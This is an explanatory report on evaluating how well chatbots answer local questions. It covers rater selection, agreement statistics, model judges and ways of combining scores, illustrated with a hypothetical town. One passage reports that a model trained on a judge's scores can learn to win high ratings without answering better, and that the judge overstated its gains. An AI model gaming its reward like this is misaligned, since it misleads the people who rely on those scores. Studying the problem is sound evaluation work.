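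Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to the human result. The table shows how much further support fell among owners than among renters.

| Group | People | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 |
| Average of the three | −0.285 | −0.242 |

The average looks good partly because the errors for Republicans and Independents nearly cancel out. A planner who saw only the average would not know that the model missed almost all of the difference between Republican owners and renters.

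People within each group also disagreed far more than the model's simulated residents did. Cai and colleagues compared the spread of answers using a variance ratio:

$$V = \frac{\text{variance of the model's answers}}{\text{variance of people's answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as the residents' answers. Suppose five Sedgewater residents rated a housing plan 1 out of 4 and five rated it 4, while a model playing the ten residents answered 2 five times and 3 five times. Both averages would be 2.5, but the variance would be 2.25 for the residents and 0.25 for the model, a ratio of 0.11. The model would match the average but miss how divided the residents were. Qwen's median ratio was 0.099. For three of the other models it was 0, meaning that in at least half of the groups the model gave the same answer every time.

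About 56% of Qwen's answers would have had to change for their distribution to match people's. The figure for two human samples of the same sizes is about 10%, so chance differences between samples don't explain the mismatch. Changing which project came first in the questionnaire also changed Qwen's gap between owners and renters by 0.367 points, more than the entire gap between human owners and renters.

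The sessions for each group had nearly identical prompts, so similar answers are unsurprising. Real Republican homeowners differ in how long they have lived somewhere, what they paid and whom they know. Increasing a model's randomness might make its answers more varied, but the extra variety would not necessarily reflect anyone's views. All eight models were fairly small, and larger ones might do better. The survey also concerned hypothetical projects near unnamed homes, so it tests whether models can represent disagreement, not whether they know a particular town.

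A chatbot doesn't need to simulate a whole town to answer the newcomer. It can report that people disagree, and a tester can check how much of the disagreement it covers. Suppose that 20 Sedgewater residents describe what the winter floods are like. Nine dread them, six talk fondly about neighbours turning out with sandbags, and five live uphill and hardly notice. If $n_v$ residents hold view $v$, and the answer conveys a set of views $A$, its coverage is

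$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v \in A} n_v$$

An account that describes only the dread, however gripping, covers 45% of the residents. Mentioning the sandbags raises coverage to 75%, and one more sentence about the people uphill raises it to 100%.

Coverage can't replace a judgment of depth, because an answer could list all three views in a dozen words without conveying the experience behind any of them. The tester should also check that the answer doesn't present a minority view as the usual one. A view may be real even if none of the 20 residents expressed it. If the answer mentions migrant families who were afraid to ask for sandbags, and the sample included no migrant families, the tester needs to talk to some before marking the claim false.

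## Human raters: who counts as a local and how far they agree

Migrant families and rowing families might describe Sedgewater's floods differently, and they might also score a chatbot's answer about the floods differently. The choice of raters can therefore change a result as much as the choice of rubric.

Suppose the newcomer asks what to do when the river rises. The chatbot replies that any household can collect sandbags from the council depot and that neighbours will help carry them. Four people score this answer from 1 to 5.

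| Rater | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Sedgewater, moved away at 18 | 5 | Remembers neighbours carrying sandbags for the whole street |
| Resident for thirty years | 4 | Neighbours do help, but the depot runs out by nine in the morning |
| Arrived last year, volunteers with the flood group | 2 | Nobody offered to help until they joined the group |
| Council flood officer | 5 | The depot is open to every household |

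The average is 4, but a tester who recruited only people born in the town would report 5, and one who recruited only recent arrivals would report 2. The volunteer's score matters most here because the chatbot's user has also just arrived. For a question about how the town has changed, the thirty-year resident would be a better judge. The flood officer knows the depot's rules best but may be reluctant to criticise the service. A tester should choose raters to suit the question and report each group's scores separately.

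### How studies decide who is local

Published rules for who counts as a local vary a lot. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which had people check cultural knowledge extracted from language models, required raters to have lived in the country for ten years and to have two parents who were natives living there. The requirement about parents excludes children of immigrants, even those who have never lived anywhere else.

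*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors, required raters to have spent half their lives in the country. Under this rule, someone who moved there at 30 would not qualify until 60, but a 20-year-old who left at 12 would. The raters were also not a cross-section of residents. Eight of the ten Korean raters were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi raters were men.

*CulturALL* (2026), a multilingual test of practical tasks, accepted native speakers, and near-native speakers who had lived and studied in the language community for more than five consecutive years. Its rater for Japanese had studied the language for ten years but had lived in the community for only one. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) recruited most of its raters by nationality through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and then asked them which culture they knew best.

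Somebody could meet all these requirements without ever having visited Sedgewater. Kariryaa and colleagues used a more flexible method in their Twitter survey. They let people name up to five cities and rate their familiarity with each from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 4 or more as familiar, so a person could be local to two places or to none.

### MENLO's raters and rubrics

Meta's *MENLO* recruited raters on a much larger scale. It has 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, each with two answers from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers wrote templates in English with blanks for details such as the country or a holiday, and native speakers translated them and filled in the blanks. At least three raters from the region where each variety is spoken then scored every pair of answers from 1 to 5, producing 81,014 annotations. The published total of 1,934 raters is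 the sum of the figures for four dimensions, so it may count some people more than once.

Two of the dimensions, fluency and tone, concern general quality, while localized tone and localized factuality concern places. Localized tone covers whether an answer uses suitable local expressions and respects local customs. One prompt asks how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Localized factuality covers whether an answer is correct, complete and grounded in the local context. One prompt asks what a guest might do to help a host family prepare for a holiday, and what those tasks symbolise.

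Two of the four headings in the rubric for localized factuality are specific to places, and the table summarises them.

| Score | Locale relevance | Local point of view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misses the basic local context | Offensive or fetishizing, for example by explaining basic local knowledge to locals |
| 2 | Grasps some context but is mostly general | Slightly insensitive |
| 3 | Generally relevant but may miss subtleties | Neutral and factual |
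| 4 | Interprets the context and its subtleties correctly | Chooses facts thoughtfully and avoids patronising explanations |
| 5 | Highly specific and fully suited to the context | Offers facts with depth even for a local, and may mention regional variations |

The penalty for explaining the basics makes sense when the user is a resident, since someone who has crossed the Rattler every day for years doesn't need to be told it is a footbridge. But the guest in the holiday prompt is a visitor and may need the basics. The same answer could get a 1 from a rater who imagines the host family reading it and a 4 from a rater who imagines the guest, so a rubric for localness should state who is asking.

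Raters also had to combine all four headings into one score. An accurate but patronising answer and a tactful but inaccurate one could both get a 2. The published agreement figures don't show how well raters agreed on local point of view alone.

The locales are mostly whole countries, and one variety, Modern Standard Arabic, isn't tied to any single country. Some prompts concern a city, such as one about getting from Ben Gurion Airport to a hotel in Tel Aviv. But raters qualified by language region, so someone who had never lived in Tel Aviv could score the answers.

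### What produced MENLO's high agreement

*MENLO* measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected by chance. Alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, was 0.83 for localized tone and 0.84 for localized factuality. Both are high for such subjective qualities.

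In a pilot, the researchers rated answers in five languages they spoke themselves and struggled to agree on localized tone. They then refined the prompts, made the guidelines more concrete and built a new rating tool. Applicants for the rating work had to pass a screening test. One or two expert raters per language gave the other raters feedback and scored some answers as a standard.

In the five pilot languages, the share of paired ratings for localized tone that were within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% after the pilot, though in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. For localized factuality, the share was 78% both in the pilot and across all 47 varieties. Rubrics and training may therefore have helped more with tone than with local facts. The researchers changed several things at once, so the separate effects of rubrics and training are unknown.

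The 78% is also hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.84. If 22% of pairs differed by at least two points, the average squared difference would be at least $0.22 \times 4 = 0.88$. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.16, so the average squared difference expected by chance is $2 \times 1.16^2 \approx 2.69$. If alpha treats the five scores as evenly spaced, it can be no higher than $1 - 0.88/2.69 \approx 0.67$. The 78% may be the share of exact matches, which could fit an alpha of 0.84, or the two figures may come from different sets of ratings.

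Screening can also raise agreement by removing people with unusual experiences. If a Sedgewater screening test required raters to give the sandbag answer a 5, the flood-group volunteer would fail. The remaining raters would agree more closely, but they would know less about what happens to newcomers.

### Do residents rate better than outsiders?

A fair comparison of residents and outsiders needs a standard that comes from neither group of raters. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used writers' labels of their own emotions as that standard. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed. For each post, they recruited three in-group raters, who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three outsiders, who differed from the writer in at least two of these.

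The in-group raters had an F1 score of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for the outsiders. On average across the emotions, they identified 29% of what the writers had reported, and the outsiders identified 24%. The difference was statistically significant, but both groups missed most of the emotions. Sharing an age group, gender and race is different from sharing a town, but the result is a reason not to assume that one resident can tell what another feels.

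*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compares how in-group and outside raters label emotion in texts written in African American Vernacular English and General American English. Agreement was low overall, with an average kappa of 0.32, and was highest for joy and anger, particularly between in-group raters. The study tested models only against in-group labels, which is reasonable for judging emotion in a community's own writing, but including the outsiders' labels could have changed the models' scores.

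*Virtual Urbanism* (2026) asked 20 Japanese participants and 16 foreign residents of Tokyo to identify nine of the city's districts from AI-generated videos without landmarks. The Japanese participants were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the foreign residents. The gap was especially wide for Kagurazaka (85% against 44%) and Yanesen (85% against 50%).

Experience of the districts probably explains much of this gap. Participants had rated their familiarity with each district from 0 (none) to 1 (continuous residence), with 0.4 for quick visits and 0.7 for regular attendance. For Kagurazaka, the Japanese group averaged 0.44 and the foreign group 0.19. For Shibuya, the averages were nearly equal (0.69 and 0.68), and the gap in accuracy was smaller (90% against 75%). The study calls all the Japanese participants "local", but the familiarity scale is a better guide to who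 knows a district.

Residents may differ from outsiders in their opinions as well as their knowledge. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, had 1,000 people in five countries rate street images. People in Santiago rated their own city up to 0.48 standard deviations lower than the other cities on positive qualities such as beauty. People in San Francisco and Santa Clara rated San Francisco higher on most of these qualities, by 0.07 to 0.31. These figures compare images of different cities, so they can't separate local opinion from how the streets look, and Santiago's images might seem less beautiful to everyone. Across all the images, the five groups' ratings differed only slightly.

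Outsiders can learn some of what they need to judge answers by reading documents. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), raters read source documents about the local facts before judging answers. They agreed 72% of the time on whether preferred answers were appropriate and 81% on whether rejected answers were factually wrong. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. An outsider with the right documents could check the sandbag depot's opening hours, but not whether neighbours help newcomers.

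Participants in Qadri and colleagues' workshops worried that outsiders would mistake harmful stereotypes for accurate portrayals. But they admitted knowing little about some subcultures in their own countries, so a rater from the right country may still be an outsider to the community portrayed.

### When agreement misleads

A high alpha doesn't show that the raters are right, because they can all make the same mistake. If a tester recruited only people who had left Sedgewater as children, those raters might all remember the same helpful neighbours and give the sandbag answer a 5.

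One of *MENLO*'s published examples asks about a food stand in Helsingborg, Sweden, that is known for its "night food". One answer got a 5 for suggesting, without giving a source, that the food had its roots in the late meals of dockers, factory workers and sailors. Another answer, which named a pizza restaurant that stayed open late and said that night food had no specific historical meaning in the city, got a 3. The first answer's history may be correct, but Swedish raters could agree that it sounded right without knowing whether it was true.

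In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of whether answers are safe and appropriate in different cultures, agreement among Korean raters was above 0.9 (alpha) for English prompts but only about 0.5 for Korean ones. The Korean prompts may have raised subtler issues on which Koreans disagree, so the higher agreement doesn't make English better for testing whether an answer suits Korea.

Agreement also depends on what people are rating. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), raters judged texts in African American Language on four-point scales. When the researchers reduced each scale to two levels, kappa was 0.75 for whether a text matched the dialect, but only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for whether it reinforced stereotypes. The researchers attribute the low figures to raters' differing attitudes towards language, though vague questions could also explain them. General carelessness is unlikely,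 since raters agreed well on dialect.

Disagreement can also reveal where a custom varies. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked five people in each of five regions of India about everyday customs and recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of its five respondents agreed. Of the 611 questions, 515 had a recorded answer in at least one region, but only 1,630 of the 3,055 combinations of question and region (53%) had one. In the remaining combinations, the custom may vary within the region, or the question may have been unclear.

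Raters' written reasons can help a tester see whether they disagree about the facts or about how serious a fault is. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), two raters examined an AI-generated image of villagers eating porridge at China's Laba Festival. Both objected that it was the wrong kind of porridge, but they differed on how much this mattered, with one scoring the image 0 and the other 0.5.

### Checking a published kappa

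Gao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.812 between the resident and the researcher who rated GPT-5's answers in the workshop test, although the final labels suggest about 0.70. The raters' original labels are unpublished, but with three possible labels and agreement on 16 of 19 items, chance agreement is at least 0.32, so ordinary kappa can't exceed about 0.77 whatever the original labels were. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when one rater chooses "correct" and the other "partly correct", could reach 0.812, but Gao and colleagues don't mention using one.

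The small sample is a bigger problem than the choice between 0.70 and 0.81, because the 95% interval around the raw agreement runs from about 62% to 94%. The researcher may also have learned the right answers from the workshops, so the result doesn't measure how often two residents would agree.

A low kappa can be misleading too. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three raters per language decided whether test questions required culture-specific knowledge. All three Danish raters agreed on 84% of the questions, but their kappa was only 0.25. They had put almost every question in the same category, so a few disagreements were enough to pull kappa down. AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.88.

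### Cost, scarce raters and privacy

Pay for raters varies widely. *CuBEs* (2026), which tests models' behaviour in 12 cultures, lists hourly rates of $13 in the United States, $7 in Nigeria and $5 in India. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* paid $20 an hour, or about $14 for an average session of 42 minutes. At $20 an hour, having five Sedgewater residents each rate 200 answers, at four minutes per answer, would cost about $1,300 before recruitment and training. Doing the same in fifty towns would cost about $67,000.

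Covering many places can leave very few raters in each. *TALES* (2025), a study of cultural errors in AI-written stories, hired 108 people from 71 regions of India, gave each an hour of training and paid them ₹1,000 for two hours' work. There were about 1.5 raters per region on average, and at least 34 regions must have had only one. The study could cover a wide range of local knowledge, but it couldn't measure agreement within regions that had a single rater.

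Finding raters can be harder than paying them. Kariryaa and colleagues advertised their survey on Twitter, where the ads appeared about 52,000 times and brought in 136 complete responses. If all nine thousand people in Sedgewater saw such an ad once and responded at the same rate, the tester would get about 24 responses, and few of them might come from recent arrivals. Even on a national recruitment site, Li and colleagues could not find enough Hispanic or non-binary participants to include either group.

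Raters in a small town also know one another. Someone scoring an answer that recommends the bakery on Mill Lane may be the baker's cousin, or may have written the online review the chatbot relied on. A tester should ask about such connections before assigning answers to raters.

Those connections make privacy harder to protect. Gao and colleagues replaced the names of towns and streets in the localness game's chats with general labels. This protects participants, but without the place names, other researchers can't check whether a recommendation was correct. In the Atlanta workshops, participants agreed to public sharing only if identifying details were left out, and the researchers paraphrased examples where necessary. Residents who checked the stories could withdraw or redact material at any time.

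In Sedgewater, a description such as "arrived last year, volunteers with the flood group" might identify one person even without a name. A tester could publish scores under code numbers and report only on groups of at least five people. But if only two recent arrivals took part, the tester would have to group them with longer-term residents, and readers might not learn that newcomers had trouble getting help with sandbags.

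## Automated raters: text matching, embeddings and model judges

Software avoids many of the costs and privacy problems of human raters and can score thousands of answers in an afternoon, but it can miss the one word in an answer that matters.

### One wrong street name

Suppose a tester asks where Sedgewater's rowing club keeps its boats. The reference answer is "The rowing club keeps its boats in the shed at the bottom of Mill Lane." One chatbot gives the same sentence but with "Church Lane" in place of "Mill Lane", which is the wrong street. Another replies "At the foot of Mill Lane", which is correct.

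Exact match gives a point only if the answer and the reference are identical, apart from details such as capital letters, so both chatbots score 0.

ROUGE-1 F1 counts the words that the two texts share:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2m}{a + r}$$

Here $m$ is the number of shared words, $a$ the number of words in the answer and $r$ the number in the reference. The Church Lane answer shares 14 of its 15 words with the reference and scores 0.93. The correct answer shares five of its six words but scores 0.48, because it is much shorter than the reference.

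Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of words, by measuring the angle between the two texts' embeddings, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. This method can account for "foot" and "bottom" meaning much the same here. But the Church Lane answer is also about a rowing club's boats in a shed on a lane, so its embedding will probably be very close to the reference's too.

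A model judge that has the reference should notice the wrong street.

| Answer | True? | Exact match | ROUGE-1 F1 | Embedding similarity | Model judge with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full sentence with "Church Lane" | No | 0 | 0.93 | Probably very high | Should reject it |
| "At the foot of Mill Lane" | Yes | 0 | 0.48 | Probably lower | Should accept it |

Short stored answers can also make a correct full sentence score lower than a wrong short answer. If the stored answer were just "Mill Lane", the wrong answer "Church Lane" would score 0.50 on ROUGE-1, while the full correct sentence would score 0.24. LocalBench's stored answers average 4.4 tokens, so a model can lose points on the benchmark by answering in full sentences.

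### How the metric changes LocalBench's ranking

Gao and colleagues scored LocalBench's non-numerical questions with all four methods. The table shows five of their 13 systems.

| System | Exact match | ROUGE-1 F1 | Embedding similarity | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 52.5 | 74.1 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 46.0 | 67.6 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 52.0 | 70.5 | 52.5 |
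| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 21.9 | 50.1 | 66.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 13.5 | 27.9 | 43.2 | 35.6 |

GPT-4.1 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro with search on the first three measures, but the judge scores Gemini almost 10 points higher. GPT-4.1 with search ranks last of 13 systems on exact match and embedding similarity, but seventh on the judge's scores.

Differences in wording most likely explain the reversal. If the judge accepted every exact match, answers worded differently from the reference account for about 15 of GPT-4.1's 47.0 points and 35 of the 56.8 points for Gemini with search. A system that has just read a web page may well reply in sentences, although Gao and colleagues don't report answer length. Refusals can't explain the reversal, because they should score zero under both exact match and the judge.

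The judge may also have been lenient. Its prompt required a yes or no but included the instruction to "consider partial credit for answers that are mostly correct". The Church Lane answer is mostly correct by word count. A longer answer also has more chances to include something right. The judge's ranking is still more believable than one based on exact match, which penalises a correct answer for using different words.

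### What 96% agreement means

LocalBench's judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people on 96% of 200 answers. The 95% confidence interval is 92.3% to 98.0%, so the judge could be wrong about anywhere from 2% to nearly 8% of answers.

These errors matter little if they affect every model equally, but they can distort comparisons if they don't. Suppose two models each answer 45% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts all the correct answers. It also accepts 12% of the first model's wrong answers, because they are long and plausible, but only 2.5% of the second's. The judge would agree with people 96% of the time overall, yet the models would score 51.6% and 46.4%. That false gap of 5.2 points is bigger than the 4.3 points by which search improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

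A difference of half a point, such as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, therefore doesn't show which model knows more. Judge error is less likely to explain the 9.8-point gap between Gemini with search and GPT-4.1, since the judge would have to treat the two very differently. Gao and colleagues give GPT-4.1's score a 95% interval of 46.1 to 47.7, but this doesn't account for errors by the judge.

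To compare models this closely, a tester needs a separate human check for each one. Two hundred answers split evenly among 13 systems would give only about 15 per system. The tester should also report the numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately, because only the difference between them affects the score.

### Judges without the answer

The 96% also comes from a fairly easy task, because GPT-4o-mini was given the reference answer and any supporting evidence. Judges do similarly well on this task in other languages. In a check of 600 responses for *MSQA*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 98% of the time on whether a response contained the stored answer.

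Agreement falls when the reference is a general norm instead of a specific answer. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning in language models, had people and two model judges decide whether responses fitted a documented norm. The judges matched about 86% of the human labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. They were usually stricter, accepting about 49% of the responses when people accepted 59%.

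For an open question, such as where to buy bread on Saturday, the judge has no reference answer. If it had no information that Hartley's had shut, it would rate the recommendation as reasonable. If the judge and the chatbot were trained on similar text, they may well lack the same fact, so the judge would be least reliable on the answers that most need checking.

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) show how large the problem can be. They asked seven models to explain customs, proverbs and rituals of the Igbo people of south-eastern Nigeria. A native-speaking linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same 1,238 responses from 0 to 2 on four qualities.

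| Quality | Linguist's average | Judge's average | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Fit with the situation | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Cultural accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Cultural richness | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The judge could recognise good Igbo but gave about ten times as much credit for cultural accuracy as the linguist did. Uzor and colleagues had also asked the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same questions. The linguist rated only 26% of its explanations fully accurate, so it was marking answers to questions that it mostly could not answer with full accuracy itself.

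The judge's scores for fit with the situation were far higher than the linguist's but ranked responses in much the same order (a correlation of 0.88). A tester could probably correct the difference in level, but the judge may have been separating fluent Igbo from broken Igbo again. For each of the seven models, the linguist's average for fit was about half the average for language, so a judge that scored only fluency could still have agreed with the linguist on fit. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) sensibly advises researchers to treat linguistic and cultural competence as separate dimensions.

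Only one human, a linguist, rated the responses, and gave each one the same score for accuracy as for richness, so the last two rows are one result. The linguist may also have been harsh, labelling 93% of the answers in English as mainly fabricated. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, and a newer judge might be more accurate about Igbo culture.

### Rating answers in pairs

A judge without a reference answer can still compare two answers. *MENLO* tested this on 1,766 answer pairs that people had scored from 1 to 5. Judges predicted the human scores, either from one answer at a time or from both side by side. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 calculated separately for each of the five scores, so that rare scores count as much as common ones.

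All eight judges did better when given answers in pairs rather than one at a time. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 rose from 32.2 to 38.5, and the share of pairs in which it correctly predicted the answer people had scored higher, or a tie, rose from 42% to 59%. Giving it three graded examples while it scored answers singly raised macro-F1 only to 33.8. A second answer probably gives the judge a point of comparison. But the human raters had also seen the answers in pairs, so some of the gain may come from matching their conditions.

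Giving judges a rubric raised their macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points when they rated single answers and 0.7 points when they rated pairs. GPT-4.1 gained 10 points on single answers.

Comparing two answers doesn't give a model judge facts it lacks, however. Given both answers and the rubric, GPT-4.1 predicted people's preference in 66% of pairs that tested localized tone but only 38% of pairs that tested localized factuality. Random guessing among better, worse and tied would be right 33% of the time. If one chatbot recommends Hartley's and another recommends a bakery that never existed, a judge can't tell that both are wrong just by comparing them.

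### Trained judges and inflated progress

*MENLO* also trained judges on human scores. Meta's Llama 4 Scout received full reward for matching the human score, half for being one point off, and a bonus for preferring the same answer as people. Its macro-F1 rose from 36.1 to as much as 45.8. *MENLO* describes this as comparable to human agreement, since the trained judge's Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90, against 0.84 among people.

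That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because untrained GPT-4.1 also had an alpha of 0.84 when rating single answers, yet it gave the same score as people only 38% of the time. The trained Llama judge matched people's scores 51% of the time, a clear improvement. Training didn't help the judge choose between answers about local facts, where it predicted 37% of preferences, slightly fewer than before.

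Developers can use a judge's scores to train a chatbot, which may then learn to get high scores without giving better answers. *MENLO* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on one judge's scores for fluency, tone and localized tone. Localized factuality was left out because the judges were so poor at scoring it. The table shows how people and a separate trained judge compared the model's answers before and after training, in the same ten languages.

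| Rater | Preferred the new answer | Preferred the old answer | Tie | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout judge | 69.7% | 9.6% | 20.7% | 0.86 |
| People | 55.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 0.36 |

The training worked, but the judge's scores overstated the improvement by 0.5 points on the five-point scale (*MENLO*'s introduction says 0.6). The judge also missed most of the cases in which people thought the answer had got worse. *MENLO* suggests that judges may favour a caricature of native-like style. A Sedgewater chatbot trained this way might mention the Rattler in every reply, earning high scores from the judge but irritating residents.

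### Which dimensions judges score well

*JuICE* asked model judges to mark errors in 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice about four countries. For example, a story set in Indonesia might treat the scent of jasmine as simply peaceful, when many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51. The table shows how many errors of each kind the six best judges found, and the dimension of localness closest to each kind.

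| Kind of error | Share found | Closest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts about a culture | 38–69% | Contextual appropriateness |
| Traits applied too widely or too narrowly | 28–47% | Geographical specificity, loosely |
| Wrong symbolic or emotional associations | 25–55% | Experiential depth |
| Essential context left out | 19–31% | Experiential depth |

Judges were best at finding plain factual errors and worst at noticing omissions. But even the best judge missed almost a third of the factual errors, which is consistent with *MENLO*'s poor results for local facts. The figures may also overstate judges' accuracy, because two earlier models helped to find the errors that people then confirmed. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted themselves.

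Some of the missed errors were debatable. In the American responses, a second person accepted only 64% of the errors a human had marked, but people accepted 84% to 86% of the errors the two models had marked. People seem to find subtler problems than models do, and to disagree more about them.

Definitions and examples of the error types helped Google's Gemma 4 31B find 39% of the errors, up from 34%, but its precision fell from 60% to 52%, so it also raised more false alarms.

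*CURE* (2025) reports better results for a model judge. In a check of 400 responses, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.81, with the highest correlation for connotation. The judge and human raters applied the same rubric to whole responses, which is easier than finding an unmarked error in a long story. A judge could also add half a point to every score without changing the correlation. Specificity was harder for both the judge and the human raters, and 38% of the large disagreements concerned fine distinctions between subgroups.

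Neither *JuICE* nor *CURE* tests street-level detail, so a gazetteer or a list of reference answers is safer for scoring geographical specificity than a model judge's own knowledge. A judge can help score appropriateness if it receives the relevant local rules. There is less reason to trust a judge alone on experiential depth, because an answer about Sedgewater's floods that omits the sandbags may look complete to anyone who wasn't there.

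### Adding search

In one *JuICE* experiment, checking claims with search, which could supply facts a judge lacks, scored lower than all ten judges in the paper's main comparison, which did not use search. Gemma 4 31B extracted 15,134 cultural claims from the responses and checked each against Wikipedia articles or Google results. Counting every unsupported claim as an error gave an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google.

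Wikipedia had no support for 11,052 of the claims, many of them presumably true but too ordinary for an encyclopedia. Google had the opposite problem of supporting claims that the responses misused. For example, Google results supported the claim that the Korean concept of *han* refers to collective grief and sorrow, but the response had presented it as mourning for the dead. In 2,122 sentences, Google supported a claim but people had still marked an error.

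The search was crude, with each claim pasted in word for word, and most of the responses weren't meant to be factual. A judge that could open the bakery's own page and check its date might catch the Hartley's error. It would have more trouble confirming that newcomers queue for a whole winter before anyone talks to them, unless a resident had written about it.

### Whose opinion the judge matches

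A judge can also match human ratings more closely for one community than for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), members of five African communities rated AI-generated stories about their cultures. GPT-5.5's scores correlated with the Hausa ratings at 0.70 but with the AmaXhosa ratings at only 0.28, and no judge's scores had a statistically significant correlation with the AmaXhosa ratings after correction for multiple tests. The AmaXhosa raters also agreed less with one another than the Hausa raters did, which may explain part of the gap.

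Adding more model judges may not help, because they can share blind spots. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns against treating agreement among models as agreement with people. It compared five model judges with three people on cultural questions. For general task quality, the correlation between judges and people was 88% of the correlation among the people, but for two more subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66%.

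*Jury Duty* (2026), which compares judges of ambiguous images with American and mainland Chinese raters, points out that agreement with "humans" doesn't show which humans a judge resembles. In Sedgewater, a judge might match the scores of people who have lived there for thirty years but poorly predict what helps someone who arrived last month. A tester would have to compare the judge with each group separately to find this out.

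## Combining the scores and choosing the places

A tester who has scored answers on all three dimensions may want to combine the scores into a single number, since that makes it easy to name the best chatbot. Several methods can be used, and the choice of method can change which answer ranks first.

### Three answers about a winter walk

Suppose the newcomer to Sedgewater asks three chatbots in February to suggest a Sunday walk by the river. The scores below, which are out of 10, and the formulas that follow are invented to illustrate how combining scores works.

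| Answer | Specificity | Appropriateness | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towpath: "Follow the towpath from the boat shed on Mill Lane to the old lock. It's safe all winter. Several residents told the history society that they learned to swim there, and that their parents spent every Sunday arguing about the regatta." | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Footbridge: "The towpath floods in February. Walk along Mill Lane to the iron footbridge instead, where people stop to see how high the river is." | 6 | 9 | 3 |
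| Caution: "Riverside paths can flood in winter, so check conditions before you set out." | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The towpath is half under water in February, so the first answer could get someone killed. An average of the three scores has the form

$$S = w_g G + w_a A + w_e E$$

where $G$, $A$ and $E$ are the scores for geographical specificity, contextual appropriateness and experiential depth, and the weights add up to 1. The plain average gives each dimension a third of the weight. The weighted average in the table gives half to appropriateness and a quarter to each of the others. The fail rule uses the plain average but gives 0 to any answer that contains a dangerous falsehood.

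| Answer | Plain average | Weighted average | Fail rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towpath | 7.0 (first) | 5.75 (second) | 0 (third) |
| Footbridge | 6.0 (second) | 6.75 (first) | 6.0 (first) |
| Caution | 3.0 (third) | 4.25 (third) | 3.0 (second) |

The plain average puts the dangerous towpath answer first because its detail and memories offset the points it loses for the flood. Giving appropriateness extra weight moves the footbridge answer to the top, but the towpath answer still beats the cautious one. If the other two dimensions split the remaining weight equally, the towpath answer comes last only when appropriateness has more than 60% of the total weight.

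Combining the three scores with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product, makes the results worse here, although it is a common way to keep strong scores from hiding a weak one. The towpath answer gets 5.6, the footbridge answer 5.5 and the caution 0, because the caution has no depth. The formula lowers the result for a low score of any kind, even though a dull answer does much less harm than a dangerous one.

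The fail rule targets the right fault, but a score of 0 is a weak deterrent. If the path were dry, the towpath answer might deserve 9 for appropriateness and average 9.3, while the caution would still get 3.0. A chatbot trained to maximise its expected score would recommend the towpath unless it put the chance of a flood above 68%. Giving dangerous answers a negative score lowers that threshold, to 33% for a score of −10 and about 6% for −100.

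The rule also depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. If two raters disagree about whether a muddy path is a hazard or a nuisance, one may give an answer 7 and the other 0. A tester should write a definition of "dangerous" before seeing any answers and have a second person check every fail.

One failed answer barely changes an average over many questions. If a chatbot scored 7.0 on 99 answers and 0 on one that sent someone onto a flooded path, its average would still be 6.93. An evaluation should therefore report the number of dangerous answers next to the average.

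### One score or three

The best argument for a single score is that people have to choose between models. A council that wants one chatbot for its website must weigh street-level detail against tact, and a published formula lets others examine that weighting. With three separate scores, three developers could also each claim to have the best model.

Combining scores can also reduce random error, if they all measure the same underlying ability. Ten algebra questions give a better estimate of someone's skill at algebra than one question does, and dropping one of the ten changes little. If localness worked like this, a model that did well on one dimension would usually do well on the others, and the choice of weights would hardly matter.

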